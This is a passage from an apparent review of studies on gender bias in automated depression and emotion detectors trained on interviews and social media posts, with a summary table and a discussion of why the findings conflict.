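Bilalpur and colleagues conclude that the measured features are fairer than the pre-trained network. A ratio of 0.741 means that one of the two rates was 26 per cent lower in one sex than in the other, but they don't report which rate or which sex. They test whether the difference in predictions is significant but not whether the difference in fairness is, and the fairness result depends on data from 18 men. None of the models is much better than random guessing, which would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a ratio near 1, so a high ratio is not much of an achievement here.

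The researchers also had recordings of 148 mothers talking with their children. Models trained on the mothers performed at or barely above chance on the patients. Models trained on the patients did just as poorly on the mothers, so the setting and the definition of depression probably matter more here than training only on women.

Such tools are likely to be used in remote appointments. In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues analysed video interviews with 73 people, using their facial expressions, voices, words and heart rates (estimated from tiny colour changes in the face). Clinicians labelled whether each person had had any mental health condition in the past 12 months, not only depression. No single source was consistently fair across gender, race, age and education. Changing the decision thresholds after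 training improved the measured fairness but lowered F1. The researchers excluded the two participants who identified as non-binary from the gender analysis because the group was too small.

### Posts on social media

Social media datasets cover far more people than interview datasets, but their labels are weaker. Aguirre and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the two Twitter datasets described earlier, in which users are labelled as depressed if they had announced a diagnosis. Their results show that grouping users by gender alone can be misleading. In the smaller dataset, F1 was 0.41 for women of colour, compared with 0.77 for white women and 0.76 for men of colour. In the larger one, F1 was 0.91 for women of colour and 0.45 for men of colour, compared with 0.84 for white women and 0.83 for white men.

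Auditing only by gender would have hidden these failures in the average for women in one dataset and for men in the other. However, the groups are small, and the smaller dataset's training data contained no Hispanic men. The researchers inferred both race and gender from the tweets.

They then gave the classifier equal numbers of people from each group. The average gap in true positive rates narrowed from 0.18 to 0.12. However, F1 for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while F1 for white women fell from 0.84 to 0.69, so most of the narrowing came from worse performance on the other groups. The usual verbal signs of depression may also be less reliable in some groups. Among white users, depressed people used "I" and "we" more than others did, but this difference was absent among men of colour in both datasets.

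Sherman and colleagues took gender from the labels that people attach to their own names in two Reddit forums, AskMen and AskWomen, rather than guessing it. They counted users as depressed if they had posted in r/depression during 2019, which was 4.8 per cent of 15,137 men and 6.3 per cent of 11,239 women. For training and testing, they used roughly equal numbers of depressed and other users and removed the posts from r/depression.

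Both models scored higher on men than on women, including the one trained only on women's posts. One model scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 and 0.707.

A shortage of women in the training data therefore can't explain the gap. The score distributions suggest that the models flagged too many women. The labels may be part of the reason, because someone who posted in r/depression to ask how to help a friend was labelled depressed. If women did this more often than men, their labels would contain more errors.

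Gierschmann (2024), in *The Role of Gender*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, also found a disadvantage for women. Gierschmann trained classifiers on social media sentences that annotators had marked for the symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory. The classifiers mostly favoured men, particularly in false positive rates. Adding reworded, machine-translated and duplicated examples to the training data reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

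A much larger study, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, January 2026), suggests the opposite. It used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people share their feelings and attach a mood, such as "lonely" or "furious", to each post. The 146,883 users who wrote the posts had stated their gender. The researchers ran word lists, trained classifiers and language models on the posts and counted how often each rated a post positive when the user had chosen a negative mood, or the reverse.

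Error rates were significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of model and overall sentiment and in 115 of 144 combinations of model and single mood, and were never significantly higher for women. The registered plan did not include the language models, but they showed the same pattern. Privacy rules kept the researchers from testing large commercial models.

In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, human readers also made more errors on men's texts, choosing the wrong emotion for 27.8 per cent of them, compared with 23.6 per cent of women's. A model trained on readers' labels would therefore have less accurate labels for men.

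Such errors can create a gender gap where none exists. If a classifier misses a share e of women's sad posts and e + Δ of men's, equal sadness will look more common in women by a factor of

(1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ).

With 20 per cent missed for women and 28 per cent for men, the factor is 0.80/0.72, or 1.11. Smirnov and colleagues found factors above 1.10 in 48 per cent of their model and mood combinations, with a maximum of 1.5. A depression detector that relies on negative emotion in posts would probably miss more men for the same reason, although the moods in the study are not diagnoses.

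### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Label | Measure | Worse served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and Plumbley, unbalanced | PHQ-8 | F1 for depressed people | men (0.28 against 0.62) |
| *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, clip-based, uncorrected | PHQ-8 | true positive rate | men (2 of 7 against 5 of 7) |
| The same model | PHQ-8 | false positive rate | women (6 of 17 against 2 of 16) |
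| Junias and colleagues, Mental-RoBERTa | PHQ-8 | true positive rate | men (39% against 53%) |
| Junias and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | PHQ-8 | false positive rate | men (36% against 23%) |
| Spitale and colleagues | PHQ-8 | accuracy | no consistent direction |
| Cameron and colleagues | PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 | ratio of positive predictions | unclear without prevalence |
| Bilalpur and colleagues | clinician's rating | equalised odds ratio | not reported |
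| Aguirre and colleagues | announced diagnosis | F1 | women of colour in one dataset, men of colour in the other |
| Sherman and colleagues | posting in r/depression | overall score | women (0.70 against 0.77) |
| Gierschmann | annotated symptoms | false positive rate | women |
| Smirnov and colleagues | author's own mood | error rate | men |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The uncorrected clip-based model misses a larger share of depressed men and wrongly flags a larger share of healthy women, yet its accuracy is almost equal, with 16 of 24 women and 16 of 23 men classified correctly. This pattern of errors is usual when a model has learned that depression is more common in women. The false alarms of GPT-4o-mini do not fit the pattern, but that model was given only one labelled interview, so it had little chance to learn the gap from the data.

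Sampling explains some of the remaining differences in results. Sherman and colleagues trained a separate model for each gender on roughly equal numbers of depressed and other users, so neither model could learn a difference in prevalence. Their result suggests that women's posts are harder to classify with these methods, or that women's labels are less accurate. On DAIC-WOZ, the direction of the gender gap can change with the choice of interviews, since depression was 1.74 times as common in women as in men in the training set but equally common in the test set.

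Chance may also explain gender gaps in results on the DAIC-WOZ test set, which has only seven depressed people of each gender. Even if a model detected depression equally well in both, it would show a gap at least as wide as five detected in one gender against two in the other in 29 per cent of such samples. Single results on this test set, including the success of a correction for gender bias, are therefore weak evidence about gender differences.

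The effect of the labels is the hardest to judge, because nearly every study uses a different label and no study scores the same model against several. The remote interviews of Jiang and colleagues would allow this comparison, since most participants have both a clinician's diagnosis and a PHQ-9 score. If a model appeared to miss depressed men under one label but not the other, at least part of the gap would come from the label rather than the model.
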